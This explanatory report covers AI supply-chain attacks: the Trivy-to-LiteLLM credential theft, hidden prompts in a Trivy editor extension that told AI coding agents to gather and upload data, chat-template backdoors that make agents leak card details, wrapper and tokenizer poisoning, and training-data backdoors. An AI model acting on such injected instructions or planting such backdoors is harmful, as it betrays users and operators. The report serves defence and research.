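LiteLLM was compromised when its developers scanned their software with an altered version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, list three decisions that made this possible in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The pipeline did not pin Trivy to an exact version. All the pipeline's steps ran in a shared environment. The credentials for publishing releases were stored in that environment as fixed secrets, where the altered scanner could read them.

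This account is probably right, but it is a reconstruction. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says the exact machine and session had not been confirmed. Hartman and Johnson say the poisoned GitHub wrapper took the token, but Dholakia and Jaff say everything ran on CircleCI, a different build service, which suggests the scanner program itself took it. PyPI attributes the theft to Trivy without qualification.

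At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. Both versions contained a credential stealer, although the source code on GitHub was clean. A program had to import 1.82.7 for the malware to run, but 1.82.8 added a start-up file, so installing it was enough (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

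Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, Hartman and Johnson give approximately three hours, and PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI also says the first report of malware arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so LiteLLM's figure would put the quarantine before the first report. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for the malware.

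The download counts differ too, mostly because the sources disagree on the duration. PyPI counts over 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a little over 40,000. Over the 46-minute window that one analysis uses, this would be about 870 a minute, which is roughly the same rate. Because LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI infers that 40–50% of them accept whatever version is newest. However, the download counts don't measure the number of victims, since a busy pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

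### Who noticed, and who escaped

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, discovered the attack because the malware had a bug. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a code editor plugin had pulled in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The malicious start-up file launched a second Python program, which triggered the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch investigated with an AI coding assistant and found the stealer.

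Better code would probably have given the attackers more time with LiteLLM, but it is hard to say whether hours or months. Trend Micro concludes that nobody would have noticed and the attackers would still be stealing secrets, which seems too strong. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users. Attackers also poisoned Telnyx, another Python package, after stealing a token through Trivy. Removing Telnyx took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and PyPI credits a pool of trusted reporters whose combined reports trigger an automatic quarantine.

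LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies and did not use the poisoned packages. Customers of the company's hosted service were also safe, as was anyone who built the library from the source on GitHub or stayed on an older version. FutureSearch points out in a follow-up analysis that a lock file, which records the exact version of each dependency, protects a developer's own builds but not the people who install the developer's library. Their machines select a version of LiteLLM afresh, and on 24 March it could have been a malicious one.

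### The harm so far

The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which the attackers reached through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They copied about 92 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content, belonging to the websites of up to 71 clients, mostly Commission departments and other EU bodies. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, and an extortion group published the data four days later.

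CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. Its evidence is circumstantial: the dates match, the attackers wanted the same kind of credentials, and the Commission was running the compromised version at the time. This evidence makes another explanation seem unlikely.

Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. According to Fortune (2026), the claim that the attackers obtained datasets belonging to Mercor's customers is unconfirmed. The extortion group Lapsus$ released a sample of what it said was Mercor's data, but SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM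 supply chain attack* says it is unclear how the group got the data.

Larger figures appeared in August. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 stolen files, of which 118,829 were data dumps from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines. That is almost the same as the number of files in the archive, so CloudSEK may have counted each file as a pipeline. Corgea (2026) cites a count of 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, but that covers the whole campaign from 19 to 24 March. Gridinsoft's *LiteLLM Breach May Have Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026) notes that an organisation's presence in the data does not prove that the attackers got into its systems. Thousands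 of organisations probably had secrets exposed, but harm has been publicly confirmed at far fewer.

### Why a scanner is worth attacking

A scanner has to read a lot, so companies give it wide access. It often runs on every build, in the same environment as the credentials the build needs. An attacker who compromises the scanner gets all this access without having to break into anything else.

Credential-stealing malware is also harder to notice inside a scanner, because a scanner already opens thousands of files and connects to the internet to fetch its lists of known flaws. Pipelines act on a scanner's results, so the attackers could have made Trivy approve their own malicious packages, though they do not seem to have done so.

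Hartman and Johnson write that the most diligent organisations, those that scanned every build, were the most exposed. This is true of this attack, but it is a poor reason to scan less, since a company that stops scanning will miss the known flaws that Trivy finds. The decision to scan was not among the three decisions that Dholakia and Jaff describe. A scanner needs to read the software but doesn't need the password for publishing it, and a pipeline that kept that password away from the scanner would have lost much less.

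### Tools and skills that instruct a model

An AI agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by editing files or running commands. It gets new abilities from tool servers and skills. A tool server is a program that provides functions the agent can call, and a skill is a set of written instructions, often bundled with scripts. The retailer might add a tool server that looks up parcels and a skill that explains how to handle a return.

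Tools and skills are both packages, with all the risks described so far. LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's machine through a tool server's editor plugin, which used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. But tools and skills can also do harm without malicious code. The model treats a tool's description or a skill's text as guidance and acts on it with the user's permissions, so an attacker can write the attack in plain English for the agent to carry out.

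Attackers tried this with Trivy's extension for code editors about three weeks before they altered the scanner. Aviatrix reports that versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13, uploaded on 27 and 28 February, contained hidden prompts that told developers' AI coding tools to collect data. The prompts were not in the public source code. According to Robert, the later version told the agent to write its findings in a report and upload it to a GitHub repository with a specific name. The extension was available for about 34 hours. Robert reports that no public repository with that name exists, so there is no public sign that the attack worked, though a private one would not be visible.

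A scanner that looks for known malicious code is poorly suited to finding such prompts, because an instruction to summarise a system's security settings could be theft in one extension and a useful feature in another. This ambiguity also means that a strict reviewer and a lenient one could measure very different rates of malicious skills in the same public collection. The harm also depends on how many people install the malicious skills. If 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious but nobody downloads them, they do less harm than a single malicious skill with 50,000 users.

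Ordinary malware has begun to exploit agents' files too. SC Media describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 that used the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, to run malicious code repeatedly. The first wave infected more than 170 packages, including the official Python library of the AI company Mistral. OpenAI confirmed that this wave had compromised two employees' devices and taken some credentials. LiteLLM escaped that time because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install the library. AI agents can also publish harmful packages themselves. In a 2026 evaluation, one agent uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

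### Tensorlake: installing the sandbox

Tensorlake sells a sandbox, a closed environment where AI agents and the code they write can run without reaching anything valuable. Developers control it through a package on npm. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers identified a malicious release of this package on 8 October 2026. The malware ran during installation, before a developer had used the product.

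Tensorlake's sandbox isolates agents and generated code, and it did not fail. The malware was in the package, which developers install directly on their own computers and build machines, where cloud keys and publishing tokens may be accessible. It searched for those credentials, browser data and the configuration files of AI development tools. Companies using Tensorlake to contain untrusted code therefore also had to trust a package that ran outside the sandbox.

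Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, or a little over one a minute, so perhaps 13 people or machines had downloaded it by then. At the rate PyPI measured, LiteLLM would have been downloaded about 8,600 times in those 11 minutes. A quick response therefore protects a small package's users quite well, but a compromised popular package can do a lot of damage in minutes.

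### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began signing its container images. On 21 October, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

In March the attackers bypassed the official pipeline, and a suspicious user could have noticed that GitHub had no release matching the package on PyPI. In October, however, the malicious version came out of that pipeline, as SolarWinds' had. The improvements made after March had not prevented the attack. The company first said that the attackers had to defeat several independent security controls, then warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete.

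### Counting only what somebody found

In the Trivy and LiteLLM cases, the attackers published through accounts or pipelines that were authorised to publish, and GitHub and PyPI worked as designed. Each theft also made the next one easier, because the credentials from one project opened others. The risk is therefore greater than the first section's arithmetic suggests, because that arithmetic assumed each component takes a fixed amount of effort to compromise. A component that was hard to attack may become easy within days if compromising another one reveals its password. The Tensorlake malware tried to automate this step by republishing any packages that a victim's account controlled.

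The short detection times for Tensorlake (11 minutes), LiteLLM in March (two and a half hours) and Telnyx (under four hours) cover only attacks that somebody detected. Suppose attackers compromise 100 packages in a year. Half the attacks are crude, and researchers find all of those within a day. The other half are careful, and each has a 10% chance of being found within the year. At the end of the year the public record will contain about 55 attacks, 91% of them found within a day, and it would look much the same if there had been no careful attacks. Defenders will actually have caught only half of the 100 attacks that quickly.

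Correcting for this requires checking packages that have not caused a crash or an odd alert, rather than studying the known cases more closely. After March, LiteLLM compared its previous 20 releases on PyPI with the matching source code and found no discrepancies. This is useful evidence, but only about one project, and the method would miss malicious code that was already in the source. If researchers did the same for a random sample of widely used packages, they could begin to estimate how many compromises of this kind have gone unnoticed.

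## Code, templates and names that travel with the weights

When the retailer's engineers download a model from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for open models, they get a repository, which is a folder of files named in the form owner/model. The repository stores the weights as tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. It also contains smaller files that control how a program loads the weights, what text reaches the model and what the customer reads. An attacker can change these smaller files without changing the weights.

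| Part | What the retailer assumes | What it can change | What would expose a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensors | They are the numbers the maker trained | Any answer | Comparing hashes with the maker's copy, if the maker published the same format |
| Configuration | It holds harmless settings | How the program builds and runs the model, and sometimes which code it loads | Comparing it with the maker's version |
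| Tokenizer | It matches the model | The text the model receives and produces | Converting text to tokens and back, which exposes garbling but not an added token |
| Chat template | It only marks who wrote which message | The instructions the model works under | Comparing it with the maker's version |
| Loading code | It only loads the model | Anything the server's account can reach | Malware scanners, with gaps |
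| Repository name | It still belongs to the same owner | All of the above | Pinning an exact revision |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash of the weights matches the maker's, the retailer can be confident that nobody has altered them. But the match doesn't verify the template, the tokenizer or the loading code, which control how the server uses the weights.

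### Weights files that can run code

Python programs often save data with pickle, a format built into the language. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python executes them when it loads the file, as Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* explains. Most of the instructions are routine, such as creating a list or storing a number. But some data needs special code to rebuild it, so pickle also has instructions for importing a function by name and calling it. Whoever wrote the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs commands on the machine. Loading a malicious file therefore runs the attacker's code before the engineer has used the model.

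Hugging Face developed an alternative called safetensors, which stores the numbers with their names and shapes. Hive Security notes that the format has no hook for running code when a file is loaded. The format has no place for code and verifies nothing, so *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, is misleading when it describes safetensors as a way to verify embedded code. The numbers may still carry a backdoor learned in training, and the repository may still contain a malicious template or a separate Python program that the engineer agrees to run.

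Many models still come as pickle files, so hubs scan them. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on every file each time somebody changes a repository. It also lists the functions that each pickle file imports, but the list is hard to interpret because harmless files import functions too. The hub also runs a scanner from JFrog, a security company, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog acknowledges that code inside weights files is not always malicious.

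JFrog claims that its scanner removes 96% of the false alarms that other scanners on the hub raise. Suppose this is right, and the other scanners flag 1,000 files, of which 10 are malicious. Removing 96% of the 990 false alarms leaves about 40, so about one alarm in five is real instead of one in a hundred, and a person might look into it. But the figure comes from JFrog itself, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the scanner misses.

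Scanners miss some attacks. ReversingLabs reported malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025. Late that year, JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* described three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan, a popular scanner for pickle files, each of which would let a malicious file pass. JFrog sells a competing product, but anyone can test its claim. The flaws show that an informed attacker could have evaded PickleScan, but they don't show what share of malicious files it misses. Nobody seems to have published that share, and measuring it would require a collection of malicious files found by other means.

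In September 2025, Trail of Bits wrote in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that people who download models have "little to no protection" against malicious files. Trail of Bits was introducing its own scanner, and the claim understates the protection from scans that hubs already run. But an attacker can evade a scanner that searches for dangerous functions by using one that the scanner doesn't recognise. Refusing pickle files altogether is a better policy than relying on scanners wherever a safetensors version exists.

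### A backdoor in the chat template

The chat template runs every time the model does and marks which parts of the conversation come from the operator, the customer and the assistant. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker replaces the template.

They worked with GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the tokenizer's settings and the template into one file. GGUF is popular for quantised models, which have rounded weights so that they can run on cheaper hardware. Model makers usually publish only the full-precision weights and leave the conversion to volunteers, so people are used to downloading GGUF files from strangers. Because rounding changes the weights, the retailer can't check a volunteer's file against the maker's original by comparing hashes.

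The attacker in this study downloads a legitimate GGUF file, replaces the template and uploads the result under their own account. They never touch the weights or the training data, and they have no access to the victim's machines. If T(m) is the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, the altered template produces

- the attacker's instruction followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase;
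- T(m), unchanged, if it does not.

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can run to hundreds. The added instruction comes before the operator's instructions, and the model processes it as part of them. At the retailer, the added instruction could be to promise a full refund to anyone who used a particular phrase.

Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the clean or altered template with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average.

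Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so the model behaves the same with either one and no test of its answers could tell them apart. However, Fogel and colleagues chose triggers that users would type unprompted, such as a request to answer precisely, so testing is more likely to expose the attack than it would be with a secret phrase. If one customer message in a hundred contains the trigger, a test set of 500 real messages has a more than 99% chance of including it. The tester would still have to notice that the answer was wrong.

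In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, models included the address in 90% of replies when told to show it openly, 81% when told to hide it in a comment and 67% when told to encode it. They never included it without the trigger or with the clean template. Three of the models gave similar results on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, as one would expect, because every engine runs the template before the model processes any input.

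Larger models were often more vulnerable. With the trigger, the smallest Llama model answered 19% of the questions correctly and the largest answered 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, though they say they have not shown that one causes the other. Qwen3-4B was the least affected and answered 68% correctly. The study did not include the closed models that companies rent out, which don't come with a template that a stranger could replace.

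The consequences are worse when a model can act. Fogel and colleagues used an altered template with Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, and had the agent buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases when the trigger was present, and a third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%. A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the malicious instruction comes from the template rather than from outside text.

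### What the hub's scanners found

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, which checked them for malware signatures and unsafe pickle code and ran scanners from two outside companies. They report that the files passed, and publish a screenshot of one, a Phi-4 model whose scan finished without warnings. One screenshot is weak evidence for a claim about the whole hub, but the result is easy to believe because none of these scanners checks what instructions a template will pass to a model.

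They had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system, but that it might consider it in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

This danger does not seem new for a company that accepts files from strangers, because anyone who can persuade the retailer to use an altered GGUF file could have altered its weights instead. Replacing a template is easier, though, because it takes minutes and no training, and the attacker can write the bad behaviour in plain English. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who opens the template can read it.

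Inference engines can restrict what code a template runs, and developers added this restriction to llama-cpp-python after the disclosure in May 2024 of a flaw that could let templates take over the machine. The restriction doesn't help here because adding text is a template's normal job. Fogel and colleagues propose comparing a template with the maker's official one, but they worry about false alarms because many organisations customise templates for good reasons. They also propose that hubs scan for the typical pattern of a backdoor. They expect such a scanner would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they don't report building one, and they admit an attacker could disguise the pattern.

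The retailer needs only one template, so its easier option is to take that template from the maker's repository and tell the engine to ignore the one in the GGUF file. Some engines accept a separate template file, and the instructions for reproducing the Browser Use trial load the malicious template this way.

Hugging Face could probably do more too. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on the hub in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks, and then only new ones. Attackers could flood the reviewer with trivial variants, but a hub could label templates that nobody has reviewed yet.

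### A wrapper that needs the right metadata

Many applications surround the model with a wrapper, code that prepares the prompt and cleans up the reply, and keep its settings in a separate metadata file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) paired an unaltered model with a wrapper that misbehaves only when used with a particular metadata file.

The wrapper contains an innocent-looking piece of text, the marker. The metadata file contains a keyed hash of the marker, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and an ordinary hash of the wrapper's code, ignoring comments and spacing. After the model replies, the wrapper recomputes both hashes. If both match the file, it alters the reply. Otherwise, it passes the reply on unchanged. Someone who inspects only the metadata sees two meaningless strings. If a developer edits the wrapper's code,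 the second hash no longer matches and the backdoor stops working.

Arif and colleagues tested this with 15 models, and the two-part condition worked as designed every time. Testing many models adds little evidence, since the wrapper acts after the model has finished. For ethical reasons, they used only harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the reply. On the five models in their main comparison, the change succeeded in 91–100% of cases without defences and in 68–82% after each of four defences.

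The second range is hard to interpret. One of the "defences" was to sign the model but not the wrapper or the metadata, and such a signature can't affect what the wrapper does. Yet the attack's success rate on one Llama model fell from 98% to 75%. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering, so the drop may have little to do with the defences. They add that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, would block the attack.

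The secret key is a bigger problem because it is not in the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the victim's server while the wrapper runs. But Arif and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot run arbitrary code there. An attacker who only uploads files to a hub would struggle to supply the key under that restriction. The attack makes more sense for a contractor who delivers the wrapper and also sets up the server. A stranger could leave out the key and publish a wrapper with a plain malicious condition, but a reviewer would be more likely to spot it. The study does support the narrower point that reviewing each file separately can miss behaviour that depends on two of them.

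### A token that is harmless until somebody moves it

In the wrapper attack, the malicious code is at least present in one of the files. In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a component that does almost nothing where the attacker puts it and causes harm only after a developer combines it with something else.

Developers often build a new model by combining existing ones, which may have different vocabularies of tokens, the pieces into which a tokenizer cuts text. Tokenizer transplantation copies tokens from one model, the donor, into another, the base. Inside a model each token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it, and a vector from the donor has no meaning in the base. Common tools get round this by using the tokens that both models share. They express the new token's vector as a weighted sum of the shared tokens' vectors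 in the donor, then apply the same coefficients to those tokens' vectors in the base:

x(donor) ≈ Σ βⱼ dⱼ, and then x(base) = Σ βⱼ bⱼ,

where dⱼ and bⱼ are the vectors of shared token j in the donor and the base, and βⱼ is its coefficient.

The two sums can differ greatly. Suppose two shared tokens have coefficients 1 and −1. If their vectors in the donor are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), they nearly cancel and leave (0, −0.1). If their vectors in the base are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the result is (2, 0), which is 20 times as long. The real attack works in many more dimensions. The attacker chooses coefficients so that the donor hardly responds to its sum, while the sum in the base points towards that model's average internal state, so the base keeps producing the token. The attacker's only change to the donor is to add this one token.

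Liu and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five small models, with 256 prompts from each of three collections. In 10 pairs, the base produced the planted token in at least half of its replies on one or more collections, while the donor never produced it in more than 5% of its replies on any collection. One donor model, Gemma-2-2B, worked against 13 bases, though the attacker had to design a separate token for each. On eight of those bases, the token appeared in over 99% of replies on average. Magikarp, a standard scanner for suspicious tokens, missed the planted token in all 20 pairs.

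Further training only partly removed the problem. After Liu and colleagues trained adapters on two of the combined models, the token mostly disappeared from replies to prompts that resembled the training data. But when they asked the models to continue Wikipedia passages, the token still appeared more than 87% of the time.

The attack works only if the developer uses one of the vulnerable tools and accepts the donor's extra tokens without checking them, and the attacker has to guess which base the developer will choose. The attack can also only insert a string into the output, such as an insult or a hidden tag, and the insertion is conspicuous. In one of the milder examples, the token appeared in 66% of replies. If replies are independent, the chance that none of ten test replies would contain it is about 2 in 100,000. Even a brief test of the combined model would probably reveal the problem,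 but a developer who relied on earlier tests of the two original models would have no warning. The retailer faces a similar choice when it adds an adapter to a base model that somebody else has already tested.

### A trusted name with a new owner

An attacker who uploads a bad file usually has to persuade somebody to choose it. Taking over an abandoned name avoids this, because programs that already use the name will fetch the file automatically.

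When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this. If the owner deleted the account without transferring the model, the model disappears and programs that request it fail, which warns their operators. If the owner first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model under it, the redirection stops and the same line of code fetches the attacker's model without any interruption.

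Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues listed models whose owners no longer existed. They registered an owner's name, uploaded a model containing code that opened a remote connection, and deployed it through the catalogue. On both services they gained access to the environment running the model, although Google's was a container with limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose names an attacker could claim. They don't report any criminal use.

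Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment. This should catch most abandoned names before an attacker registers them. But once an attacker has registered a name, the model has an owner again, so the scan would also need to detect that the owner has changed. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained, and Hugging Face does not seem to have announced a change to its rule since.

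The retailer can protect itself by pinning the model to one exact revision of the repository. Hugging Face stores models with Git, which computes each revision's identifier from its contents, so an attacker who registers the name can't produce different files with the same identifier. The download then fails instead of delivering the wrong model. The retailer also needs its own copy of the files to keep the assistant running when that happens. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen revision already had a malicious template, because every later download will include it.

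## Backdoors in the weights

The retailer could pin its base model to one revision, check that the hash of the weights matches the maker's and supply its own chat template, and still end up with a backdoored assistant. Somebody may have trained a backdoor into the weights, so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger.

### How training produces a condition

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones in a set of examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which the input contains the trigger and the "correct" output is whatever the attacker wants. Training then minimises

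L(θ) = Σ ℓ(F(x; θ), y) + Σ ℓ(F(x′; θ), y*).

θ stands for the weights, F for the model and ℓ for the loss on a single example. The first sum, the only one an honest developer would minimise, covers the clean examples, each with an input x and a correct output y. The second covers the poisoned examples, each with a triggered input x′ and the attacker's chosen output y*.

Both sums can be small at the same time because they concern different inputs. For example, the model's output could be

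g(x) + K·t(x),

where g(x) is an honest model's output, t(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and K is large enough to force the attacker's answer. Without the trigger the second term is zero, so the model is exactly as accurate as the honest one. The attacker doesn't have to write t(x), because training on the poisoned examples tends to produce something like it. A real network only approximates this formula. Its accuracy on clean inputs may drop a little if the trigger detector uses up capacity or responds to inputs without the trigger.

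*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated such backdoors in image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if it scores well on test images the company has never seen. The first network read handwritten digits, and its trigger was a single bright pixel in one corner. The experiments covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. A network without a backdoor read 99.5% of digits correctly, and the backdoored networks' error rates on images without the trigger were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. When the trigger was present, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's answer more than 99.9% of the time.

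Their second network classified traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. It misread 90–94% of stop signs bearing a sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker's design. Its average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor. With one of the three sticker designs, though, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%. A customer who could compare it with a network without the backdoor might have noticed the drop.

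Gu and colleagues also found neurons in a traffic-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present, much like t(x). When they strengthened these neurons and retrained part of the network, accuracy on signs with the sticker fell sharply. Accuracy on clean signs fell more slowly, so the neurons probably had some effect on those signs too.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

The attacker in *BadNets* controls the whole training process. An attacker who can only post web pages and hope a developer collects them controls a tiny part of the data. Earlier researchers assumed that such an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

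Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

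The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how garbled the output was by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict from what came before. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at the end of training for every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. This backdoor therefore needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

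The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if the old assumption of 0.1% were right.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
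| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The poisoned share of the data may matter so little because more clean text only adds terms to the first sum of the training objective. That text doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the attacker's rule. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, because packing many poisoned examples into the same step made the attack less efficient.

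The same pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, so that it obeyed harmful requests only when they included a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results.

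The study does not show that 250 documents could make a large commercial model steal passwords. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

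The attacker's documents also have to get into the training data. If a developer's filter removes nine in ten of them at random, the attacker needs 2,500 documents instead of 250, which is still not many. But if the filter recognises the type of document and removes all of them, the attack fails however many the attacker writes. Documents that end in gibberish seem fairly easy to recognise.

A filter could also look for text that pairs a trigger with a suspicious response, but it would miss some poisoned text, as *Winter Soldier* by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) shows. They computed texts that push a model's weights in the same direction as training on a secret prompt and its response would, and left the pair itself out of the training data. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters still learned the response, although less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned. The method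 requires knowing the model's design and its tokenizer. Bouaziz and colleagues propose it as a way for dataset owners to detect who has trained on their data, and the responses their models learned were a few random tokens rather than harmful actions.

### Fine-tunes, adapters and teachers

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model doesn't have to get past anyone's data filter. Fine-tuning is also cheap, and a backdoor may need few poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. With 90 of those refusals (2%) poisoned, the model obeyed more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't.

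The attacker can also publish only an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 stores about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Some of the agent experiments below show that an adapter this small is enough for a backdoor.

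Many people besides the original developer could plant a backdoor. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists those who fine-tune a model, merge it with another or convert it to a smaller format. He argues that a model's country of origin is not evidence for or against a backdoor, and that users should assess the exact file they run.

Companies sometimes train a small, cheap student model on a larger teacher model's outputs so that it imitates the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a side effect of this, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A student trained only on these numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. The researchers did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different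 base models.

The student's training data contains nothing about cats, so subliminal learning could in principle carry a hidden trait past any filter that looks at content. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in models with public weights. It depends on the rank of the student's adapter, and it disappears when training changes all the weights instead of an adapter. One of their students learned a preference for wolves from number sequences, under a standing instruction that it was ChatGPT. With the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about animals when the adapter had rank 8 and in 18% when it had rank 256, compared with 9% for a model without the training.

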